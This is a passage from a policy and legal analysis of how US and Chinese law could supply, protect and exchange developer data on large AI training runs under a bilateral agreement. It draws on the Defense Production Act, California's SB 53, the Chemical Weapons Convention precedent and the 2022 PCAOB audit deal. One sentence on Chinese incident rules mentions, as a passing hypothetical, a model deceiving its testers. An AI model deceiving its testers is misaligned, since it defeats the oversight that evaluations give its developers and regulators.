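*Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) addresses a different demand, a review system the Trump administration was considering in May 2026 that would give the government "first access" to new models. The paper concludes that compelled disclosure of a model does not fit neatly into any of the Act's titles. Title I covers contracts, Title III covers incentives, and Title VII is a "potpourri" of provisions that help officials run the Act. Title VII's information power exists to find weak points in supply chains that the country would need in a war.

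Their argument is strong against a demand for the model itself but much weaker against a demand for the size and dates of a training run, since they accept that section 705 lets officials question companies and inspect their records. A number in a developer's log is an ordinary business record. An official who used section 705 to ask for a copy of the weights, which are the product itself, would have to persuade a court that "information" includes it.

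The purpose of the demand is a harder problem for a compliance commission. Section 705 covers information that officials need to administer or enforce the Act. A request for data on training runs resembles a traditional survey if Commerce wants to learn how much computing capacity the United States could use in a war. But if Commerce asks because the State Department has promised the data to another government, a developer could object that the request serves a different purpose.

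Officials could reply that an agreement limiting dangerous AI protects national defence, and that they need data from American developers to carry it out. That is a respectable argument, but they would be using a statute about industrial production to run an arms control system. Courts have become less willing to find large new powers in old, general wording. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, notes that the Supreme Court recently used this reasoning, known as the major questions doctrine, to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. Requiring about 15 companies to fill in a form is a far smaller step than imposing a worldwide tariff, so the doctrine might not apply, but a developer's lawyers would still raise it.

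Title I of the Defense Production Act would be a more aggressive alternative. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which would not let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein thought Hegseth probably meant Title I and called that an enormous escalation from Biden's reporting requirement. He also thought Biden's order had made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act does not apply to AI at all.

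In principle, the government could use Title I to order a developer to sell it access to a model for testing. But Commerce's rules normally let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply, and many of the models that worry officials will be unreleased. If the government insisted, Rozenshtein expects a company to obey under protest, because refusal can be a crime, and within days ask a court for an emergency order. A delegation could hardly promise figures by a fixed date if they depended on the outcome of that case.

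### Short renewals and gaps in the Act

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* lists four provisions exempt from expiry, and section 705 is not one of them. The annual defence law passed in December 2025 moved the date from 30 January to 30 September 2026. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reported on 18 September that the Act was now due to expire in December.

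The new date presumably came from the stopgap funding law that Trump signed at the start of September. That law funds federal agencies until 11 December and extends other programmes to the same day, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), drafted in December, would extend the stopgap to 19 March 2027. If the Act's date moves with it, section 705 will remain in force for about three more months.

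The DPA Modernization Act, H.R. 7688, would renew the DPA for longer, until 30 September 2031. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but no senator had introduced a matching bill by 13 August, and H.R. 7688 will die if it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The bill would also limit the use of Title I to declared emergencies and disasters. The new reports it calls for would come mostly from federal agencies explaining how they use the DPA, so it would not revive Biden's reporting system for developers.

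These dates matter because an international agreement would still require declarations even if Congress had not renewed the Act. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least two lapses in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. If declarations were quarterly, a gap as long as the one in 1990–91 could affect three in a row. A phrase in section 705 gives the President the power to obtain information for two years after the Act ends. But the expiry clause also covers section 705, so a developer that did not want to report could argue that this power had expired.

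### Other sources of developer data

The opt-in safety reviews under Trump's June 2026 executive order are one such source. Ball and Frazier had proposed a similar system the month before. Under their plan, developers would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, two or three weeks with a model before releasing it. If the Center found that the model could help attackers, the federal cybersecurity agency would help likely victims prepare. Ball and Frazier expected developers to agree, partly because nobody wants to be blamed for an attack that a test could have predicted, and partly because a working voluntary system makes a compulsory one less likely.

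This is a sensible way to prepare for the release of a model that is good at hacking, but a poor basis for a declaration that lists every large training run, because developers with something to hide are the most likely to stay out. The tests also concern models that companies plan to release, whereas a limit on training would cover models that companies keep for their own use.

Voluntary reporting works better for an incident channel, since a company under attack usually wants help. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies legal protection when they share information about cyber threats, but it has been renewed only for short periods. According to GovConWire, the September stopgap extended it only to 11 December.

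*Export controls* gave the government more power over one developer in June 2026, when it placed them on Anthropic models. The Bureau of Industry and Security can demand records from anyone whose goods or technology fall under its export rules, and it can attach reporting conditions to a licence. These powers would help officials find out where a controlled model had gone. Officials would learn much less about a model that a company trained in the United States and used only in its own offices there, because there may be no export to license.

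Cloud companies are another possible source of data. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main American sanctions law, that would have required American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their chips. The rule would not have covered American developers. Ball and Frazier think courts would probably reject any attempt to base a review system for American companies on that law.

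The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can order companies to file special reports and can subpoena documents. CBS News reported in October 2026 that it had confirmed subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. In 2024, Bullock and colleagues thought the agency's powers might be useful for tracking AI development but were unlikely to support a licensing system. An investigation can uncover far more about one company than a quarterly form would, but it covers unfair or deceptive business conduct, and a developer can exceed a compute limit without deceiving any customer.

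The Federal Trade Commission is unusual in having express statutory permission to share confidential files abroad. Under the US SAFE WEB Act of 2006, it can share them with foreign law enforcement agencies that are investigating fraud or similar practices and promise to keep the files confidential. This permission would not cover a compliance commission of diplomats, which does not investigate fraud. But the Act shows that Congress is willing to authorise sharing when it knows who will receive the files and why.

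The most relevant compulsory law is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, a total that includes later training of the same model. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish their safety frameworks and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

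SB 53 would help with incident alerts. It does not require developers to report the size of each run, so it would not supply the data for a coded record. State officials may send incident reports to the federal government after considering the risk to trade secrets and national security, but the law does not mention foreign governments. A state could not make its own arrangement with China without the consent of Congress, which the Constitution requires for agreements between states and foreign powers.

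The government could also seek reports as a customer. Bullock and colleagues considered it reasonably likely that officials would use conditions in federal contracts to oversee AI. A contract could require a developer to report its large runs and consent to officials sharing the figures with a named foreign delegation. But it would bind only developers that wanted the government's business, and the Anthropic dispute shows how seriously the two sides can disagree over contract terms.

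Congress could replace these partial powers with a general duty to report. Bills on incident reporting and on frontier risk are pending in the House, but they will also lapse on 3 January. An earlier House bill, the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act of 2024, lapsed with the previous Congress. It would have had federal standards officials study voluntary incident reports.

### Passing the data to another government

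Suppose Commerce has used section 705 to learn about the run of 6 × 10²⁶ operations, and the developer marked its answer confidential. An American delegate now wants to read the figure to the Chinese delegation.

Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act is the Act's own confidentiality clause. If a company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not publish or disclose what it told them unless the President determines that withholding it would be "contrary to the interest of the national defense". An official who wilfully breaks this rule commits a crime. The clause makes no exception for foreign governments, so the delegate needs the President's determination before sharing this information with them.

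The President could probably justify such a determination. If the United States withholds its figures, China will withhold its own, and American officials will know less about Chinese training runs. Judges are also reluctant to second-guess a President about national defence. But the clause leaves it unclear whether one determination could cover every future declaration or the President would have to make a new one each quarter. A future President could also refuse to make one, so the promise to declare would depend on who held the office.

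The Trade Secrets Act, a broader criminal law, forbids federal employees to reveal a company's trade secrets, processes, operations and certain financial figures unless the law authorises the disclosure. Employees who break it lose their jobs and face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. A developer would surely argue that the size of an unreleased model's training run is on this list.

In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that an agency's regulation can count as authorisation by law, but only if the agency made it properly and a statute gave it the power to do so. Commerce therefore could not permit disclosure to China by regulation alone. The President's determination under section 705(d) would probably authorise disclosure of data collected under that section, because Congress provided for it. Disclosing data from another source would need separate authorisation.

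An international agreement might not give the US government the power to collect and share the data. The Supreme Court ruled in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that some treaties bind the United States towards other countries without becoming law that American courts can enforce. Unless the treaty's text or a statute makes it domestic law, an official who relies on the treaty takes a personal risk. An informal deal such as the 2026 incident channel would protect officials even less.

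Removing the developer's name does not clearly solve the problem, because the Trade Secrets Act protects certain facts about a business and a coded entry still contains those facts. Officials could argue that nobody can connect those facts to the company, but that will often be untrue. A national total is legally safer if it conceals each company's contribution, and Commerce already publishes combined figures from its industry surveys. However, a total is little use for checking a limit on single runs.

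Export controls add a restriction that depends on the content of the data. They cover technology as well as goods, and under the Commerce Department's rules a conversation can count as an export if it reveals controlled technology to a foreigner. The size and dates of a training run are unlikely to qualify, since nobody can build a model from them, but training code might. An engineer could also export controlled technology without handing over any documents, by explaining to the Chinese delegation how a developer got more work out of its chips.

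The export rules make exceptions for some government activities, but an exception that covers a federal official may not cover a company expert at the same meeting. A licence issued beforehand would be safer, and it could list the subjects the expert may discuss. With China as the other party, the developer would want that licence in writing.

The simplest way to resolve most legal obstacles to sharing a developer's data is to get the developer's consent. If the developer agrees that officials may share a particular figure with a particular delegation, it would have little basis to claim that they revealed a secret without permission. Consent would not replace an export licence. Relying on consent would also give each developer a veto over part of the national declaration, which is tolerable for a voluntary alert system but a serious weakness in an agreement with binding limits.

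### First Amendment objections

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. A company could argue that a compulsory report is forced speech, even if the report goes only to officials. This objection is weakest when the government asks for plain facts. Companies routinely report their income, their workplace accidents and, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, their chemical output. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court accepted rules that made advertisers disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their services, as long as the rules were reasonably related to a legitimate purpose and not too burdensome. That case concerned advertising, so it is not an exact match for a confidential report to officials.

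A demand for opinions is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court considered a California law that made online businesses write reports on how their services might harm children and give the reports to the state on request. The court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies offer opinions on a contested subject. It made no difference to the court that the reports would go to officials rather than the public.

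The wording of an AI form should reflect the difference between facts and opinions. "How many operations did this run use?" and "Did you test the model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and on what date?" are factual questions. "How likely is this model to cause a catastrophe?" asks the developer to take a position on a matter that experts dispute. The government may have a strong enough security interest to ask it anyway, but it would have to defend the question under a stricter test.

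Red-team results can include both facts, such as how many harmful tasks the model completed, and judgements, such as whether that result is acceptable. A government that wants such a judgement can have its own testers write it. The date of the test and its result on an agreed measure will usually be enough for a compliance commission.

Commands to change a model raise a separate First Amendment question. Rozenshtein suggests that if a developer's training choices are a form of editorial judgement, forcing Anthropic to remove safety restrictions would make it express values that it rejects. He considers the matter unsettled, because in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court protected some decisions that companies make through algorithms, while several justices questioned how far that protection extends. A developer would have difficulty using this argument against an ordinary declaration,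 because reporting the size of a training run does not change the model's output.

### How the 1998 Act handled chemical companies

The United States has passed a law requiring private companies to supply data for an arms control treaty. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, and the treaty took effect a few days later, but it did not provide a working system for collecting data from American chemical plants. Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act in October 1998, and the Commerce Department issued its regulations at the end of 1999. The United States did not submit its industry declarations until 2000, although they had been due within weeks of the treaty taking effect.

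An AI agreement with quarterly declarations could not work with a delay of almost three years. The training runs that worried the negotiators would be long finished, and the resulting models might be obsolete. The two governments should probably have their reporting laws in place before the first declaration is due, even if the agreement has to start later.

Title IV of the 1998 Act applies to anyone in the United States who produces, processes, consumes, imports or exports a chemical that the treaty covers, or who proposes to do so. They must keep records, give officials access to them, and submit any reports that the national authority reasonably requires to give the treaty organisation the "minimum amount of information and data necessary" for its work.

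The minimum standard comes from the treaty's annex on confidentiality, so American companies and the international inspectors work with the same test. If officials ask for a recipe when the treaty organisation needs only a tonnage, the company can object that the question goes beyond the Act. Officials can also use the standard to refuse when the organisation asks for too much.

For a limit on individual training runs, a coded record of each run would normally meet the minimum. If another government challenged a run's stated size, the minimum might also include a log or a supervised check. The standard has to apply to each task separately because a single list of required data would be either too long for routine declarations or too short for a dispute.

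The distinction between keeping records and submitting reports is just as useful for AI. An official who has to vouch for a run's size may need to compare the developer's log with its cloud bills, but neither document has to leave the country. An AI statute could give the national authority broad access to records at home while allowing very few facts to be sent abroad. If a single "minimum" test governed both, officials would either be unable to check a declaration or send too much to the other side.

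Title IV also directs officials to avoid, where possible, asking for the same information twice under different laws. It exempts certain low-concentration mixtures and by-products, so a company does not have to report a chemical that turns up by accident in its waste. An AI law could similarly exempt small experiments, provided a developer could not avoid reporting by splitting a large run into many small ones.

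The 1998 Act is much clearer than the Defense Production Act about sharing data. It protects confidential business information from public-records requests but expressly allows the national authority to give it to the treaty organisation and other member governments in accordance with the treaty. An official who follows those terms does not need a new presidential finding for each declaration.

Congress had an easier decision in 1998. The data went to an international organisation with trained staff and written confidentiality rules, and the chemical industry had helped negotiate the treaty and supported it. A bilateral AI commission would give American companies' data directly to a government whose own companies compete with them. Congress could reasonably copy the structure of the 1998 Act but allow far less information to leave the country.

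### Clauses for an AI reporting statute

The following checklist is illustrative and assumes an agreement that limits individual training runs and requires quarterly declarations. Other parts of the statute would cover inspections, public-records requests and compensation for lost secrets.

- **Who must report.** The duty should cover developers, owners of large clusters and cloud companies. It should apply to American companies that train models abroad as well as to foreign companies that train them in the United States, since the 1998 Act's phrase about people located in the country would miss the first group.
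- **What triggers a report.** The statute needs a threshold in operations, a method of counting them, and a rule for adding up the stages of one model's training. Commerce should be able to adjust the details when chips or training methods change, but only within limits that the agreement sets.
- **Which facts go in the report.** A short list of factual questions is easiest to defend under the First Amendment. Officials who want to add one should have to show that the commission needs the answer.
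- **Which records stay at home.** Developers and cloud companies should keep run logs and bills for a fixed number of years and let the national authority compare them.
- **Deadlines.** Companies should report early enough for officials to find and correct mistakes before the declaration is due. Temporary rules should apply from the first day, so that declarations do not have to wait for Commerce to finish its permanent ones.
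- **Permission to share.** The statute should name the foreign party and the commission, list the facts that officials may give them, and say that this counts as authorisation under the Trade Secrets Act. It should also override section 705(d) for the same facts if Commerce collected them under the Defense Production Act.
- **Export licences.** Officials and company experts need permission to discuss the listed facts without a separate licence each time. Training code, weights and technical methods should stay under the ordinary rules.
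- **Notice to the developer.** Before sharing anything outside the list, officials should tell the developer what they plan to disclose and give it a short time to object. An attack in progress justifies an exception, with notice afterwards.
- **Other uses of the data.** Congress has to decide whether the Federal Trade Commission or prosecutors may use the reports. Wider use would help with enforcement, but it would give developers a reason to answer as narrowly as possible.
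- **State reports.** The statute should say whether a federal incident report also satisfies California's law. If it does, California's officials will want a copy.
- **Penalties.** The 1998 Act set a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for a record-keeping violation, which a large developer would barely notice. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is more serious, and a fine linked to revenue would be harder still to ignore.
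- **Duration.** The reporting duty should last as long as the agreement does, plus enough time to settle questions about the final declarations. It should not expire with the Defense Production Act.

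## Getting matching data from Chinese developers

Congress is unlikely to let officials share American developers' figures unless China supplies the same kind of figures about its own. Chinese officials already have wide powers to question AI companies, probably wider than American officials have. But Chinese law makes it risky for a company to answer a foreign government directly, so the commission would get almost all its information about Chinese developers through the Chinese government.

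The United States has some experience with this arrangement. In 2022 its audit regulator gained access to the records of accounting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, after China had refused for more than a decade and the United States had threatened to expel about 200 Chinese companies from American stock markets.

### What Chinese officials can already demand

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, runs a register of algorithms. Under rules in force since March 2022, a company whose recommendation service could influence public opinion must report the algorithm's type and use and submit a self-assessment report within 10 working days of launch. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply the same filing duty to chatbots and similar services and add a security assessment. The Administration publishes the names of services that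 complete the generative AI process, and had listed 346 by March 2025.

Article 19 of the Interim Measures comes closest to giving officials the power to collect data for a declaration. A provider under inspection must explain the source, size and type of its training data, its labelling rules, and how its algorithm works. It must also give "necessary" technical and data support. The article does not mention chips or operations, but officials could probably use the support requirement to get the size of a training run.

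The main weakness of these rules is that Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A developer could therefore train a very large model for its own researchers, or for customers abroad, and file nothing under the Measures, even if the training run exceeded an agreed limit.

China's security laws are broader but less suited to routine reporting. Under Article 35 of the Data Security Law of 2021, police and state security officers can obtain data they need to protect national security or investigate crime, and a company that refuses risks a fine of up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist intelligence work in general. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months, which may be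 too short for a commission that asks about a training run a year after it ended, and the requirement does not cover training logs. An amended version took effect on 1 January 2026 with a new article on AI, which provides for closer monitoring of risks but does not require developers to report anything.

China's existing rules set shorter deadlines for incident alerts than California's. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report a fairly serious cybersecurity incident within one hour, and most other network operators within four. California gives developers 15 days for most AI incidents. But the Chinese deadlines apply to network security, so the theft of a model's weights might count, while a model deceiving its testers probably would not.

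Like the United States, China would therefore need a new rule to collect figures on every large training run, but it could probably issue one much faster, as it did for chemicals. In December 1995, sixteen months before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, the State Council ordered companies to report their production and use of controlled chemicals. Congress passed the American equivalent eighteen months after the convention took effect.

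### Chinese limits on sending data abroad

Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. In serious cases, the authorities can fine an organisation up to 5 million yuan and close its business. A commission of diplomats may not count as a law enforcement body, but few Chinese developers would want to risk a court deciding that it does.

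Other restrictions depend on the type of data. Article 31 of the Data Security Law leaves exports of "important data" to separate rules, under which a company can apply to the Cyberspace Administration for a security assessment. Winston & Strawn's *Updates on Audit Oversight Cooperation Between U.S. PCAOB and Chinese Authorities* (2022) overstates the law by describing it as expressly prohibiting these exports. Rules issued in March 2024 also let a company assume that its data is not "important" unless officials have told it otherwise, directly or in a published notice. By contrast, the government decides what is a state secret, so it can block access to a developer's records by classifying them.

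The Chinese government itself can still declare the data. Under Article 36, officials are supposed to handle foreign requests under international agreements, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. Article 19 of the Interim Measures forbids officials to leak trade secrets or provide them to others unlawfully, so an AI agreement should establish that declarations are lawful. The Trade Secrets Act creates a similar problem in American law, but in China the authorities that want the agreement can usually solve it.

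These laws matter more for direct contact. If an American delegate asked a Chinese engineer an unexpected question, the engineer would be wise to say nothing until a Chinese official approved the answer.

### How Washington got access to Chinese audit papers

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after a series of American accounting scandals. The Board inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States, wherever those firms are based. It reads their work papers, which record how the firms checked their clients' accounts, and decides whether the checks were sufficient.

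The Board inspects firms in more than 50 jurisdictions, but China blocked its inspections for years. Chinese rules from 2009 required foreign regulators to let Chinese authorities lead any on-site inspection or to rely on their results. The two sides signed a memorandum on sharing information in 2013 and tried a pilot inspection of one mainland firm in 2016. According to Winston & Strawn, the inspectors could not finish because the authorities withheld some papers and blacked out parts of others, saying they might contain sensitive information or state secrets.

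China also strengthened its legal position by passing a revised Securities Law in December 2019. The law bars foreign securities regulators from investigating directly in China. It also bars anyone from sending documents about securities business out of the country without the consent of the China Securities Regulatory Commission.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. Under the Act, a company's shares could no longer trade in the United States if a foreign government's position kept the Board from fully inspecting the company's auditor for three years in a row. The Board found in December 2021 that China and Hong Kong were obstructing its inspections, which counted as the first year. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022) estimated that about 200 Chinese companies worth $1.3 trillion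 traded on American exchanges, and said the approaching deadline probably led Beijing to negotiate.

The Board, the Chinese securities regulator and China's finance ministry signed a Statement of Protocol on 26 August 2022. The PCAOB's August *FACT SHEET* (2022) lists its main terms:

- The Board alone chooses which firms, audits and possible violations to examine, without consulting Chinese authorities.
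- Inspectors can see complete work papers and keep the information they need.
- They can interview, and take testimony from, anyone who worked on the audits.

Winston & Strawn add that inspectors could read certain "restricted data" only in a closed setting, but could keep this data if the inspection required it. Inspectors could also pass it to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, for use in enforcement.

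### Two accounts of the same agreement

The governments never published the protocol, reportedly at China's request, and described it differently. American officials stressed the Board's independence. The Chinese regulator spoke of planning inspections together after "thorough communications" and said its own officials would obtain and transfer all documents and take part in interviews. The Congressional Research Service worried that Beijing could use this role to steer or slow the work, and that requiring the Americans to operate from Hong Kong would keep them at a distance.

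The Board tested the agreement before accepting that it worked. According to the PCAOB's December *FACT SHEET* (2022), the Board chose KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, and told the firms and the Chinese authorities of its choice only after the agreement was signed. It began with five audits and added three more as it learned about the firms' work, one because of something a firm disclosed on the first day. It deliberately included kinds of audit that China had kept closed, such as those of large state-owned companies.

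More than 30 staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong. The team was more than twice the normal size and stayed about three weeks longer than usual. The Chinese regulator received a list of witnesses on 22 August and produced them on the Board's timetable. The Board also set two transfer dates, one halfway through the fieldwork and one at the end, to test whether documents would arrive, and China met both.

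On 15 December the Board decided that it had complete access and withdrew its 2021 finding. The next day, the Chinese regulator gave its own account, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *China Securities Regulatory Commission Officials Answered Reporter Question Regarding Progress* (2022). The regulator said that the Americans had received the papers "through the Chinese regulator", that Chinese officials had taken part in the interviews, and that some data, such as personal details, had received "proper treatment" under the agreement.

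Both accounts are probably accurate, since Chinese officials could have delivered the papers to Hong Kong without choosing which ones to include. Closed viewing may also explain why China spoke of special treatment while the Board reported no redactions. The witness interviews are harder to judge because employees may be less candid with a government official in the room, and the Board could not easily measure that.

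### Findings and later disputes

The inspectors found serious deficiencies in all four audits they reviewed at KPMG Huazhen and in three of the four at PricewaterhouseCoopers, according to the statement released with the reports (PCAOB 2023). In all seven, the Board's staff thought the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its work. These deficiencies did not mean that the clients' accounts were false. The Board considered the results typical of first inspections in a new country.

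Together, the two firms audited 40 per cent, by market value, of the companies that Chinese and Hong Kong auditors covered. The Board expected to reach 99 per cent by the end of 2023. In November of that year, it fined three China-based firms and four people a total of $7.9 million, according to the PCAOB's *All International Updates*. By then, Congress had cut the time before delisting from three years to two.

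American suspicion has continued. In February 2026 the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, Paul Atkins, told senators that new members of the Board would examine how good the Board's access was. *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) described this as a response to suspicions that China was gaming the agreement. In October the Board's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China, the first such visit by a head of the Board. He met senior regulators in Beijing and watched inspections in Shanghai, according to *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (China Economic Review, 2026). So inspectors were working on the mainland by then, which should ease the earlier worry about Hong Kong at least a little.

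### What an AI agreement could borrow

The Board's right to choose its own files is probably the most useful term. Suppose China declares twenty coded training runs, three of them with false sizes, and the American delegation can ask for supporting records on five. If it picks the five at random, it has a 60 per cent chance of including at least one false entry. If Chinese officials can steer the choice, the chance may be zero. The delegation should do better than random selection if it picks suspicious entries, as the Board tries to do by selecting risky audits.

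Testing access before accepting it would also work well for an AI commission. The Board decided beforehand what complete access meant, then asked for files that China had refused to provide. An AI commission could hold a trial round in which each government declares some finished runs and the other chooses a few to query. A trial that covered only old models from cooperative companies would not prove much.

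An AI agreement could also copy the Board's practice of inspecting auditors rather than the companies they audit. The foreign delegation could examine the work of a Chinese testing laboratory or auditor that had already checked the developer's logs, including what the checker compared, what it failed to resolve and who signed the result. This would expose less than opening the logs, although the work papers would need enough detail for an outsider to spot a careless check. The delegation's published reports could follow the Board's, which refer to audited companies by letter ("Issuer A") and omit material that American law keeps confidential.

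The comparison is weaker because the files contain different things. A Chinese official argued in 2022 that audit papers generally contain no state secrets, personal information or large sets of user data, since their purpose is to record whether the auditor did its job. That argument doesn't extend to training code or model weights. The Board's right to keep what it needed would be very dangerous if applied to weights.

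China may also have agreed partly because its most sensitive companies were leaving American exchanges. Two weeks before the signing, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. WilmerHale's *Three Reasons the PCAOB’s Agreement With China May Not Have Changed* (2022) suggested that such departures might make Beijing more permissive, although the Board could still ask about past audits. An AI agreement cannot let developers avoid declarations by moving their largest runs into a state laboratory, because the runs that most worry the other government might then be the first to go undeclared.

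### Replacing the delisting threat

Erica Williams, who chaired the Board in 2022, said in the PCAOB (2022) announcement that the access was "only possible because of the leverage Congress created" with the delisting law. The history supports her, although she had an obvious interest in praising Congress. In 2016 the Chinese authorities had the papers and withheld some of them. In 2022 many of the same institutions delivered everything the Board requested within weeks.

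They could also share such papers when they trusted the recipient. RPC's *US and Chinese regulators sign landmark agreement on inspection* reports that Hong Kong's audit regulator began receiving mainland papers from the finance ministry in December 2020, under a 2019 memorandum. The obstacle for the Americans seems to have been a lack of political consent much more than an inability to collect the files.

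Washington has no threat quite like that for AI. Chinese companies wanted to raise money in New York, and American law set a condition for doing so. Leading Chinese AI developers do not need an American stock listing to train models. Access to advanced American chips would be the closest substitute as a source of leverage, but the American side has kept chip controls out of the 2026 talks, and China could respond by restricting minerals that chip makers need.

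A delisting-style penalty would also punish companies for their government's position, so a Chinese developer that wanted to cooperate could suffer along with one that did not. Withholding matching data is the more natural sanction in an AI commission. If China failed to support its declaration, the United States could suspend its own next declaration until China did. That is a much weaker threat than losing $1.3 trillion of listings, and it works only while each government values what it learns from the other.

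### Can Beijing get company data more easily?

The Chinese government could probably compel a single company to provide matching data. Officials can combine several broad laws with control over licences and state funding, and a developer is unlikely to win a court order against the security services. An American developer can challenge a demand under the Defense Production Act and may delay it for months.

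Companies sometimes resist informal pressure. In 2021 the ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York although the Cyberspace Administration had reportedly urged it to wait. The regulator opened an investigation within days and fined Didi about 8 billion yuan the following year. A developer aware of this case would probably answer questions about its training runs.

A complete and accurate national declaration is more demanding, because officials have to know which companies to ask and the companies have to report honestly. Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain then listed on Nasdaq, invented about 2.2 billion yuan of sales in 2019. Neither Chinese nor American regulators caught it. Investors who had sent people to film its shops reported the suspected fraud anonymously. The power to demand a company's books is of limited help if nobody suspects the company or if the books are false.

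Responsibility within the Chinese government is also divided. The Cyberspace Administration runs the AI filings, while the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees telecoms and handles China's chemical declarations. Local governments that have invested in a data centre may be reluctant to report that it is half empty, or that a favoured company broke a limit. Officials in Beijing may therefore not have a figure that a city official in Guizhou knows.

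Even where Beijing has better data, the American delegation receives only what Beijing chooses to pass on. Beijing's strong powers over developers make an honest declaration more accurate, but they also make it easier for Beijing to have companies prepare matching false records. Washington should therefore care less about how much data Chinese officials can collect and more about whether the American delegation can choose which entries to check.

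### Equal duties under different laws

In August 2022 the Chinese regulator announced that the audit agreement was reciprocal and let each side inspect firms in the other's territory (statement reposted in moomoo's *China Securities Regulatory Commission Enter Into Audit Agreement*). But hardly any American companies sell shares on mainland exchanges, so nearly all the inspections ran in one direction. An AI agreement would be more balanced, since both countries have developers with data to declare.

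Identical wording could still produce unequal results. Suppose each government promises to provide data on large training runs "to the extent its law permits". The United States might provide very little without breaking the promise if a court blocked the Commerce Department's demand or the reporting statute expired. China could also keep the promise if it collected everything and then classified the entries it didn't want to share as state secrets.

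It would be better for the governments to promise a result. Each would supply the same facts about every run above the threshold, by the same date and to the same standard of accuracy, changing its own law first if necessary. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. China has joined the convention. The United States has not, but it accepts much of it as customary law. The convention's rule would not protect an informal arrangement, which is one argument for putting any duty to exchange firm-level data in a binding text.

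The governments also need a short list of facts that neither may withhold as secret. For a limit on individual runs, the contents of a coded record would be enough. Without such a list, a repeat of 2016 is quite likely, with inspectors finding the important page missing and the host government alone deciding whether there was a good reason to withhold it.

American developers would object that they bear more of the risk even under identical duties. China can compare an American declaration with court filings, company reports to investors and coverage from a fairly aggressive press. Washington has fewer public sources on Chinese developers, although several of them publish detailed technical papers. An equal exchange of declarations could therefore leave China better able to check American figures than Washington is to check Chinese ones.

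Beijing is unlikely to accept a text that imposes extra checks on China alone, so equal quotas are more promising. Each delegation could, for example, query five entries a year and require supporting records for two of them. China could use its queries on matters that American newspapers had not covered, while the United States might need all of its queries for basic facts. The quota would give the less informed side some control over what it learned, though it would not remove the imbalance.

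The agreement should treat delays caused by court challenges separately. If an American developer won a court order delaying its entry, the United States could declare that the entry was missing because of litigation, give the expected date and supply the other entries on time. China should have the same option. To discourage lawsuits filed to delay an entry, the agreement could cap the delay at, say, 90 days, after which the missing entry would count as a failure to declare.

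## Writing confidentiality rules for governments and companies

Once two governments exchange records of training runs, each will hold commercial secrets belonging to the other country's developers. The Standing Consultative Commission kept its work secret mainly through its privacy rule, which barred it from publishing its proceedings without mutual consent. Negotiators could easily copy that rule for AI, but it would give developers very little protection.

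### What a privacy rule leaves open

An agreement between governments binds only those governments. Suppose an engineer from an American developer advises the US delegation, hears the size of a Chinese company's largest training run, and tells colleagues. The United States has probably broken its promise to China to keep that information confidential, but the engineer may have broken no law, because the developer never signed the agreement and Congress never made the promise part of American law.

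A ban on publishing proceedings also doesn't cover the disclosure that developers probably fear most. A Chinese official could hear a figure from an American developer in a meeting and quietly pass it to a company in Hangzhou without breaking the ban.

Domestic law can also expose the records. In the United States, a journalist can request an agency's files, a court can order them produced, and a congressional committee can demand them. A promise of confidentiality to a foreign government does not automatically block any of these.

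Negotiators need several layers of rules to close these gaps. The treaty has to limit how governments use the data and whether they can publish it. Domestic law has to penalize officials and company employees who break confidentiality, and exempt the files from public records requests. The commission also needs working rules for grading each document by how carefully it must be handled, listing who may read it, and storing, copying, returning and destroying it.

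### Secrecy under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty body in The Hague, collects data from private chemical plants worldwide. Under its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. They store data, where possible, in a form that does not identify the plant. Inspectors may not record anything they happen to see that is unrelated to compliance.

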